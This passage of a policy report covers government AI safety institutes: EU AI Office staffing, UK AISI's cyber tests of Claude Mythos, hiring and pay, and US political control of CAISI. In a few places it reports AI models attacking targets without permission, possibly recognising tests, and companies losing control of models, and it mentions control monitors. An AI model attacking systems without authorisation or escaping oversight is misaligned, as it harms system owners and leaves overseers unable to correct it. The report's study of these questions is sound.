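The office may also struggle to check the answers it receives. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. UK AISI, by comparison, has more than 100 technical staff but no power to compel anyone. Uuk describes an open letter, signed by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and others, which warned that the law's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, and to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary,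 fines and removal from the market.

### Why companies agree to tests

Reich thought companies accept voluntary testing because it lets them say credibly, "we are not grading our own homework". He thought this incentive was as strong in 2025 as it had been in 2023, despite the change of administration.

Companies may also want to benefit from security agencies' secret knowledge, which a classified test can draw on. This would explain why they submit models to tests whose results the public never sees, even though such tests do little for their reputation.

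The September dispute showed how weak these incentives are against pressure from a company's own government. Anthropic presumably valued UK AISI's approval as much that month as it had in April, but it still withheld Mythos 5.1.

The benefit to companies is also why Reich worried that people would read the tests as safety certificates. Staff at the American institute were "always at pains" to say they were not a certification agency. Their results had no bearing on, for example, whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice.

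People are most likely to mistake a government institute's test for an endorsement when it finds no serious problem. The model may have recognised the test, or the institute may not have had time to get the best performance out of it. People are unlikely to read UK AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra as an endorsement, because it describes a model attacking targets without permission. An institute can reduce the risk of misreading by publishing its methods and limits along with its findings. CAISSI can't do so for tests it keeps private, and the company is still free to mention that those tests took place.

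### The international network and China

The institutes also compare methods across borders. The founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes included the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore, Canada, France and Kenya. Members organise the work in different ways. Japan set up its institute in February 2024 inside a public agency for information technology, and Singapore gave the job to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University.

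China is not a member of the network. Reich, who helped to launch it, described two possible designs. A network based on democracy and human rights would unite political allies and leave China out. One based on the science of AI safety would share the best available tests with any government that wanted to take part, because every country has an interest in preventing the worst accidents and attacks. A third option was to leave the question open for the time being, which Reich said a foreign policy specialist might call "deliberate strategic ambiguity".

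Reich wanted public scientific bodies to stay out of geopolitics as far as possible. An audience member warned that excluding China could produce two sets of professional standards and something like an arms race. Reich replied that if governments could not provide a shared forum, scientists would have to create one outside government. He added that, to his knowledge, Chinese scientists had attended the Bletchley summit, and that unofficial dialogues offered other ways to include them.

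The disagreement is partly about what the members would share. Methods for measuring whether a model deceives its users can be shared with anyone at little risk, but a detailed test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon might help someone build one. Even a network based on open science would therefore have to withhold some material from some members.

Some scientific cooperation with China takes place outside the network. In November 2026 a programme of the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, published a report led jointly by Qiao Qian of Renmin University, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. Ó hÉigeartaigh also chairs the scientific panel that advises the EU AI Office, so he connects the Chinese and EU systems, which share no institute network. Contributors included Alibaba, Huawei and the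 French nonprofit SaferAI.

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, used public information up to the end of August to assess how ready 24 countries were to deal with the risks of frontier AI. Most had set up institutions but were weaker at technical testing and at verifying what companies told them. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report proposes that countries coordinate their safety evaluations so that others can compare and review the evidence. It does not represent any government's position and leaves out military AI, where cooperation would be hardest.

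### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks and to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

In Irving's first few days at the British institute, officials asked him to comment on the wording of the text and check the technical details. A researcher at a company or university would have had to know that officials were drafting it, and then find someone willing to pass on comments.

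Irving's recollection is good evidence that the government consulted him. He doesn't say which words changed as a result, so it's unclear how much he influenced the text. The commitments were also voluntary, and companies could stop honouring them however well they were written.

### The tests of Claude Mythos

UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview are the best public example of what a government institute can add. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and held it back from general release because of its hacking ability, outsiders disagreed about whether the danger was real. Governments wanted independent verification, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Anthropic had given UK AISI early access, and the institute had run similar tests on other models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier ones.

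The institute first used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed expert-level challenges 73% of the time. Before April 2025, no model could complete any challenge at that level.

Such challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack combines dozens of steps across many machines. The institute had therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus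 4.6.

Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about one in ten to six in ten. The institute capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving as it approached the cap, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better.

The test had other limits that may have made the model look more dangerous than it is. Nobody was defending the simulated network, it lacked common security tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview failed on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computing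 part, so the result is weak evidence of its skill with industrial systems.

These conclusions soon went out of date. In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" could be partly luck, but no model had finished "Cooling Tower" before.

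In November 2025, the institute estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster rate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, although it was unclear whether they reflected a new trend or a one-time jump.

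By December the institute's researchers had built a harder test, a company network called "Zero Energy" whose design had passed a security review and in which they deliberately left no way in. With their safeguards disabled, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both found a way in (AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026)). This result greatly weakens the suggestion made in April that such models might be dangerous only to badly protected systems.

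### Influence on decisions

Some effects of the Mythos tests are public. In its report, the institute told organisations to install security updates, control who has access to their systems and keep thorough logs. It also referred them to a certification scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency. The institute and the centre had already published joint advice on frontier AI.

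The effect on ministers is harder to trace. Irving writes that the Mythos results were widely taken up in the British and other governments, but he names no decision that followed from them. In October, Narayan was preparing to tighten the rules on how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches. Butcher's account of these plans mentions warnings to ministers from the heads of the intelligence agencies but not UK AISI's tests, although the agencies may well have seen the results. Narayan's effort to restore the institute's access is better evidence that ministers valued its work, since it meant pressing the White House to reverse a decision.

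Companies have also adopted AI control defences, which UK AISI has studied. No developer was using them when the institute began its research, but OpenAI and Anthropic now both run monitors that check what their AI agents have done. Irving welcomes the change but does not claim credit for it, and the companies' own researchers were working on the same problem.

Irving says that much of the institute's influence happens "behind the scenes" and adds, "I assure you it is happening." As its chief scientist, he was in a position to know, but he was also encouraging readers to apply for his job, which gave him a reason to present the work favorably. Governments rarely publish the advice behind their decisions, so the lack of public proof is only weak evidence against his claim.

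## How governments hire safety researchers

A government that wants to test frontier models has to recruit from the same small group as the companies that build them. It also has to follow hiring rules designed for ordinary officials, which fix pay by grade, require open competitions, exclude many foreigners and limit outside interests. These rules exist for good reasons. Open competition, for example, stops ministers from giving public jobs to their friends, but a researcher with an offer from Anthropic may not wait for the process to finish.

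Britain has made the biggest exceptions to its usual hiring rules to recruit safety researchers. The EU has made smaller exceptions, and its AI Office went at least a year and a half without a lead scientific adviser. The United States has borrowed experts from universities and nonprofits, some of which keep paying them, and American politicians and journalists have argued for years about whose interests these experts serve.

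### Pay

The UK AI Security Institute gets around civil service pay scales by paying its technical staff a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance". Its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, says staff receive the allowance in their normal paycheck and can spend it as they like.

The AI Security Institute published its full pay range in its *Misuse Red Team* advertisement, which sought people to attack the safeguards on frontier models and closed on 30 September 2026. The employer also pays 28.97% of the base salary, but nothing on the allowance, into a pension. The last column of the table shows what this comes to.

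| Level | Total salary | Base | Allowance | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,613 |

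At Level 7, the salary and pension contribution together are worth about £166,600 a year. The institute calculates the contribution on only the base part of the salary. If it paid the same percentage on the whole salary, the contribution would be about £42,000 a year, which is about £20,400 more. Promotion from Level 6 to Level 7 doesn't increase the contribution, because the base salary is the same at both levels.

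In a 2025 advertisement, the top level also paid £145,000, with a £68,770 base and a £76,230 allowance. The institute has since moved £5,835 from the allowance to the base. At the current rate, that adds about £1,690 a year to the pension contribution, but the total salary hasn't risen, so it has fallen after inflation. The same thing happened at Level 4, which an earlier AI Security Institute advertisement listed with a base of £42,495 and the same range of £85,000 to £95,000.

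The British government will pay more than £145,000 for some AI jobs. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office offered up to £163,000 for a director to promote and track the use of AI across departments, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026). That is a management job, so it is only loosely comparable to research jobs.

AI companies pay far more than governments. Technical workers at the top companies "can easily earn" seven-figure dollar packages, and a few get hundreds of millions, according to Transformer's 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel estimated that a suitable candidate for the EU's top scientific post could earn six or seven figures at a leading company.

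At the exchange rate Transformer used, UK AISI's top salary of £145,000 is about $196,000. A company package of $1 million is about five times that, or about four and a half times the salary and pension contribution combined. The company figures are rough because they don't separate safety researchers from other technical staff, or London from San Francisco. Company packages also often include shares, which can lose value. A junior researcher choosing between two jobs in London probably faces a smaller gap, but a senior one would still give up a great deal of money to work for the government. A later section covers why some do.

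The EU AI Office pays less than UK AISI. Transformer found salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000 in the office's recent job postings. The top of that range is roughly £89,000, which a UK AISI researcher can earn at Level 4. EU staff pay very little tax, so the gap in take-home pay is smaller. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that people in almost any other sector would consider these good salaries, but that they don't compete with what AI experts can get elsewhere. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales, which leave officials little room to improve an offer.

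### Slow recruitment

Even with the allowance, the speed of hiring was a problem for UK AISI. The people it wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission is the regulator that makes sure people enter the British civil service through fair and open competition. This usually means advertising a post, considering everyone who applies and choosing the best on merit, which can rarely be done in a week.

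Under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act, the Commission can exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it, or if the appointment is part of a government employment scheme. The institute's parent department relied on the first ground in 2024. It told the Commission that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal, and that the specialised skills it needed did not exist elsewhere in government.

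The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals", which approved a class of appointments in advance. The institute could recruit a small number of people without open competition, provided that the jobs were of an agreed type and that candidates went through technical and behavioural interviews. It had to report regularly on how it used these approvals. Once the Commission was satisfied with the reports, it raised the number of exceptions the department could make, and it has since offered the same approach to other organisations.

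Hiring without open competition risks favouritism, especially in a field this small, where many candidates will already know their interviewers. The interviews are one safeguard. Another is that the Commission publishes every exception it approves at Pay Band 2 (the director grade of the senior civil service) or above, though this presumably leaves out most researchers.

Kate Owen, the Commission's chief executive, says it achieved all this "not by lowering standards" but by applying its principles flexibly. Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology adviser, said the process had let the institute compete for people whom employers worldwide wanted. Both were describing their own project, and neither gave figures for how long hiring now takes. The 2026 advertisement lists six possible stages, from an initial assessment to an interview with senior leaders, and a candidate who had to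 complete them all would be unlikely to finish within a week.

The institute has grown fast. By August 2025 it had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that the government had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy so that it could work like "great startups within government". Class approvals don't fully explain this growth, because the institute also started with £100 million, about twice what the EU AI Office had, and could hire foreigners.

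Hiring at the EU AI Office took several months in 2025. Uuk, who follows the AI Act for the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for applicants published in July, covers about 40 contract posts in 2027 for people to help enforce the AI Act, including specialists in evaluations, interpretability and alignment.

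Applicants had to register in the EU's general recruitment database and then fill in a separate form by 8 September 2026. Whenever a post becomes free, officials look through the forms for the best matches. They may then invite those people to a computer-based multiple-choice test, an interview or both. Doing well in both does not give someone a right to a job. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six. The recruitment depends on the EU's 2027 budget, so the Commission can postpone or cancel it.

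A researcher who applied in September could therefore wait well into 2027 for a one-year contract. That might suit someone who already has a secure job in Brussels, but it is a poor offer for someone who could instead join a company that hires in a week.

### Nationality rules and security clearance

UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, where suitable British candidates are hardest to find, and can sponsor their visas. For other jobs it follows the normal civil service rules, which require Commonwealth citizenship, settled status in Britain or something similar.

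Security clearance requirements are harder to relax. Everyone at the institute needs a criminal record check and a basic security check before starting. The *Misuse Red Team* advertisement states a strong preference for people who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check, the next level up. That check and the one above it usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level, developed vetting, usually requires ten.

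An American researcher who moves to London can therefore start work almost immediately, but would normally have to wait two years for any of these clearances and ten for the highest. The wait matters little for most alignment research, where the relevant knowledge is public, but much more for tests involving biological weapons or cyberattacks, which can draw on the security agencies' secret knowledge.

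The EU is stricter about nationality. The July 2026 call accepts only citizens of EU countries with thorough knowledge of one official EU language and satisfactory knowledge of a second. Transformer also described pressure to balance all 27 nationalities. Baneth doubted that any written rule requires this and thought it was an unspoken political wish. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said there are very few European AI experts to choose from, and that those in demand often move to the United States or prefer cities such as London or Paris to Brussels.

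EU institutions can employ non-EU citizens under certain conditions, but doing so can provoke political opposition. In 2023 the Commission chose Fiona Scott Morton, an American, as its chief economist, a role in which she would have had a say in fines on large technology companies. She withdrew after a backlash that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, joined. Kroet (2025) recalled the case in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* because the Commission was again looking for an expert with influence over American companies, and this time said it would prefer a European.

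The Commission has more freedom when it takes advice from people it doesn't employ, and these outside experts can make up for some of the staff it can't hire. According to the European Commission, the scientific panel that can send alerts to the AI Office includes members from outside the EU, such as Sahar Abdelnabi of Egypt. In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which companies had lost control of their models. The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts, including panel members, to evaluate models on its behalf.

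In the United States, most civil service jobs are open only to citizens. Security clearances are normally limited to citizens too, which excludes many of the foreign researchers at American companies and universities.

### The vacant posts in Brussels

All these obstacles affected the EU AI Office when it looked for its two most important safety specialists. In June 2024, weeks after the office opened, Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) reported that every leadership post had a named appointee except the head of the AI safety unit and the chief scientific adviser. The Commission expected to announce both appointments that summer.

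The EU first looked for a scientific adviser for its AI Office among people who already worked for the EU. Petropoulos and Reddel, who work at a Brussels think tank, objected that the EU was very unlikely to already employ a scientist of the right calibre. They also thought good researchers would not join an office without a well-qualified leader. They pointed out that in less than three months, UK AISI had hired people with a combined 50 years of experience at frontier AI companies.

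MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser* reported that the Commission opened the post to outsiders after its internal search failed. The Commission advertised the job in November and December 2024 and received dozens of applications. In May 2025, Kroet reported that it still hadn't chosen anyone. Both posts were still vacant when the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect that August.

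The Commission has since filled these posts. In December 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the safety unit would get its first head, an official with two decades of experience in digital policy. The adviser's post, still empty then, later went to Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who studies how to check and control systems whose behaviour is partly random. The University of Oxford announced the choice in *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* as the EU was starting to enforce key parts of the AI Act. Abate is Italian, so the Commission did not need an exception to its nationality rule. He is also listed as a member of the scientific panel.

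Despite these delays, the safety unit still had technical expertise. Its first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, and others came from Google and UK AISI. But at least two members of the AI Office moved to UK AISI in 2025.

The office as a whole has grown more slowly than planned. In the autumn of 2025 it had more than 125 staff and intended to hire another 35 by the end of the year, which would have made about 160. Some months later, after Anthropic's Mythos model had raised doubts about whether the EU could enforce its own rules, the EU's technology chief, Virkkunen, said in a parliamentary answer that the office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them were in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández reported the answer in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The 36 people Stan counted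 in the evaluation unit in July may be a slightly different group.

On 31 July 2026, two days before its enforcement powers began, the Commission announced that 38 more people would join the office to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). If all 38 are in addition to the earlier total, the office would have about 180 staff. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had argued in late 2024 that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200.

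### Staff on loan to the US government

Congress never gave the US AI Safety Institute any money, which was a more basic problem than pay scales. Reich recalls that the institute ran on "couch change" left over in the Department of Commerce's budget. He jokes that one of his main qualifications was that he cost the government nothing, since Stanford kept paying him while he was on loan there from April 2024 to January 2025.

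The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and other levels of government. Congress passed it mainly to help state and local governments, which were growing quickly and needed experienced managers. *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study by legal scholars at Stanford, reports that federal agencies had begun using the Act to fill their own jobs within about five years. In 2022 borrowed staff filled nearly one in eight posts at the National Science Foundation, and the Biden administration used the Act to borrow the head of its national AI office.

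A person on loan works for the agency but remains an employee of the institution that sent them. They don't have to go through the usual competitive hiring process, and they can keep their outside salary, which may be much higher than a federal one. The law treats them as federal employees for most purposes, including ethics rules. The agency and the home institution can agree on who pays. Stanford covered Reich's salary, but in other cases the government reimburses the institution.

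The loan gave the institute an expert quickly and free of charge, which none of the British or European arrangements can do, but it limited how long Reich could stay. Stanford Impact Labs' *Rob Reich and Gabriel Weintraub Take Leave from Stanford to Advise Governments* described a planned stay of nine months, under a university scheme that supports professors who take leave for public service. Reich seriously considered staying longer, but he was using up his sabbatical and had other projects to finish before he returned to teaching. An institute that depends on loans has to replace its experts and rebuild their knowledge every year or two.

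The ordinary route into the American institute has become riskier. On the first day of the second Trump administration, the government's personnel office suggested that agencies consider dismissing staff on probation. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) explained that most new hires are on probation and that agencies can dismiss them much more easily than other federal employees. The institute was barely a year old, so nearly everyone there was a new hire. In March 2025, Reich feared that such cuts might gut it by accident, though as far as he knew they had not yet done so. In 2026 the administration also dropped Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher it had picked for the institute (see the next section). A researcher with a secure job elsewhere has to weigh these risks as well as the lower pay.

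Cui and colleagues suggest using staff loans to bring in foreign experts already in the United States on temporary visas, which would get around the citizenship rule. They admit that temporary staff can't fix the civil service as a whole, but consider loans "vastly superior to not governing at all". A later section covers proposals for new hiring powers, which would address the problem more directly.

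### Fellowships in Congress and the agencies

Other programmes place people with technical knowledge in policy jobs, including some who have never worked in government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit founded in 2022, runs the best known one in AI. It trains fellows in how policy works, then helps them find placements of one or two years. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, fellows have gone to Senate offices, congressional committees, the Department of Defense and think tanks such as RAND and Brookings. Most fellows have a background in AI or biotechnology.

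Congressional offices have small staffs that must cover every subject that comes up, so they benefit from an expert fellow whose salary someone else pays. The fellow learns how legislation gets made, which is hard to learn from outside, and gets a first job in a field where employers value government experience.

Many fellows seem to stay in policy. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment that recommended Horizon to donors, found that every fellow who had completed the programme had remained in policy or public service, counting jobs at think tanks as well as in government. Despite the assessment's purpose and broad count, this suggests that the fellowships train people who go on to make careers in policy, as well as lending congressional offices an expert for a year. Supporters and critics of the programme regard this very differently.

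### The dispute over who pays

Horizon's first funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation has been one of the largest funders of AI safety research. It was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In October 2023 Politico reported that the foundation was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Fortune (2023), summarising the report, described this as covert influence and stressed the foundation's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics quoted by Politico feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to long-term risks and away from rules that would immediately restrain technology companies.

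Republican senators had already criticized loans of staff. In December 2022 Politico reported that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was helping to fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration. Within weeks Senator Chuck Grassley opened a review of how agencies used the 1970 law and demanded full transparency about who was paying. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to several agencies that AI companies were using such staff to push "their own anti-competitive agenda" from inside the government.

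The critics in the 2023 Politico report worried that the fellows would lead Congress to regulate technology companies too little, while Cruz worried about regulation that large companies would welcome because it would hold back their smaller rivals. Both assumed that whoever pays for an expert influences what the expert recommends.

The most detailed public evidence concerns Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used documents released under the Freedom of Information Act to trace how he was hired. Jason Matheny, who had founded Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, joined the White House in March 2021 and hired Buchanan on loan from the centre. Open Philanthropy had provided almost all of the centre's funding, $97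 million between 2019 and 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, in early 2021. Buchanan later helped design limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them.

None of this shows that anyone told Buchanan what to do. The Examiner itself notes that donors often support people who already agree with them. Anthropic's letter came years after he entered the White House, and many people with no link to the company had military reasons for wanting to limit chip sales to China. According to the same documents, the government repaid Georgetown for his salary every month, so taxpayers paid it. Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethical rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had used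 the same law to hire AI experts.

His reply convincingly answers the charge that funders gave orders, but it does less to answer the complaint that they help choose which experts governments hear from. A foundation that thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic will naturally pay for fellows who take that possibility seriously, and an office that can't afford its own expert will often accept a free one. Those who think AI's main harms are discrimination or lost jobs may have no equally rich funder to send someone. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* made this case against Horizon, which has many links to effective altruism. Members of that movement often rank AI among the greatest dangers to humanity.

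Defenders of the fellowships can answer that an office chooses whether to take a fellow and is free to ignore the fellow's advice. They can also point out that without the funders, many of these offices would have no AI expert and would rely more on company lobbyists. This seems a good argument for keeping the programmes as long as governments don't pay for the expertise themselves, but it doesn't justify keeping the funding secret.

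In 2025, Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He can no longer profit from it personally, but the suspicion that funders choose the experts remains, because it is about his opinions as much as his investments. Cui and colleagues propose a more fitting remedy, in which agencies would publish more about senior staff on loan and supervise people according to what they do. Someone who hands out grants or runs a department would get much closer scrutiny than someone doing basic research.

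### Conflicts of interest

Hiring experts directly from AI companies can create conflicts of interest. Many of the people who know most about frontier models have worked for a company that builds them, and some may own shares in it or hope to go back. If governments excluded all these people, they would lose much of the experience they need. Instead, governments usually have new hires declare their interests and stay out of decisions in which they have a stake.

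The EU applies conflict-of-interest rules to the contract staff it is now recruiting, and it publishes the declarations of interest of everyone on its scientific panel. Four civil society organisations complained about how the Commission filled a more senior post, that of special envoy for industrial AI. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026) lists the case, which concerns an alleged conflict of interest and whether the Commission followed its own rules on special advisers.

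In Britain the argument has been about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who chairs ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious scientific research. In 2026 he accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to keep the chair. Chi Onwurah, who leads the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister on 4 September (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between the two jobs.

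Onwurah also asked whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by having the person withdraw from particular decisions. Withdrawing works well for a researcher who used to work at one company, since colleagues can test that company's models, but it works much less well for the chair of an agency that spends much of its money on AI-related research, who might have to withdraw from a large part of its business.

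## Political control over government AI institutes

Elected leaders can redirect a government institute without passing a law. They can rewrite its mandate, replace its director, stop it from publishing or change whom its officials report to. UK AISI and the American institute are especially exposed because each is part of a ministry and no dedicated law sets out its duties. The EU AI Office has more protection because the AI Act requires the Commission to enforce the Act's rules whoever is in charge, although slow hiring can still weaken enforcement.

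The American institute has had the most turbulent history. Between June 2025 and November 2026, the Trump administration renamed it twice, dropped one director within days, and lost another after three months. Officials also told its staff to stop publishing evaluations and brought its leadership closer to the White House.

### The new names

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Donald Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, which had asked developers to evaluate the safety of their models. Weeks later, in a speech at an international summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and said that success in AI would come from building it (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026).

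Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute a few days after that speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI institute's remit. Both statements can be true. The institute's best-known tests had concerned weapons and hacking, so specialists in those fields lost nothing, but researchers who study whether AI models discriminate against job applicants lost a possible employer and a route into government.

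The British institute also kept researching how AI systems might escape human control, although "security" doesn't obviously cover that work. It studied AI control and tested models, including GPT-6 Astra, for unauthorised attacks. Its mandate therefore narrowed less than its new name suggests.

The United States made its change in June 2025, in harsher language. According to Mitchell, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security", and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint was odd because the institute had issued no rules and had tested only the models that companies volunteered.

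CAISI's work changed less. Two people familiar with the institute told Transformer that its staff had carried on testing frontier models and doing research as they had under Biden (*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*). But in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration gave them the new task of studying whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points and censorship, and publishing the results "as appropriate". This made it harder for the institute to stay out of geopolitics, which Reich had wanted it to do.

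The institute's latest name, which includes "Super Intelligence", dates from the autumn of 2026. It is a poor guide to the institute's work because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all artificial intelligence. NIST, the institute's parent agency, now uses the term as the title of its general web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), which it last changed on 30 September 2026.

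### The removal of Collin Burns

The administration's quarrel with Anthropic began in February 2026 with the Pentagon dispute over the company's safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*. Two months later the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI, but he was out within days.

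According to MeriTalk's summary, The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department's account was different. Mitchell's sources said Burns was still in the process of joining when the department selected someone else. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. Mitchell's article initially said Burns would leave the institute, but a correction withdrew this.

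The two accounts conflict on whether Burns had already started the job and who made the decision. The department gave no reason for the decision, so its statement doesn't rebut the Post's explanation, which fits the timing. Transformer is slightly more cautious, describing hostility towards Anthropic as part of the reason.

Burns's replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Office of Science at the Department of Energy during Trump's first term.

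The quarrel did not stop the government from testing Anthropic's models, though the administration was apparently unwilling to let a former Anthropic employee direct the testing. On 5 May a spokesperson said that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month the Commerce Department removed the part of its website describing its new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer reports that it gave no explanation.

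### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that put other agencies in charge of assessing how well AI models can hack. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), sets out the procedure:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities.
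2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together select the partners who get early access, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

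The order doesn't mention CAISI. NIST appears only among the offices the lead agencies must consult, and even this was a late addition. A May draft left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultation, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The same draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model.

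The NSA's secret knowledge of cyberattacks is a good reason to give it a large role. But the order defines a covered frontier model only by its hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that resisted human control, would not qualify on those grounds.

This narrow scope is part of a wider change. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, described an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, which includes aligning models with human values, to AI security, which includes protecting AI from cyberattacks. The briefing also found that the order did not make clear who should do technical work such as developing the tests. Some officials reportedly thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

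### The halt to publication

On 9 June, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the Journal's story. CAISI's staff could still test models and share the results inside government.

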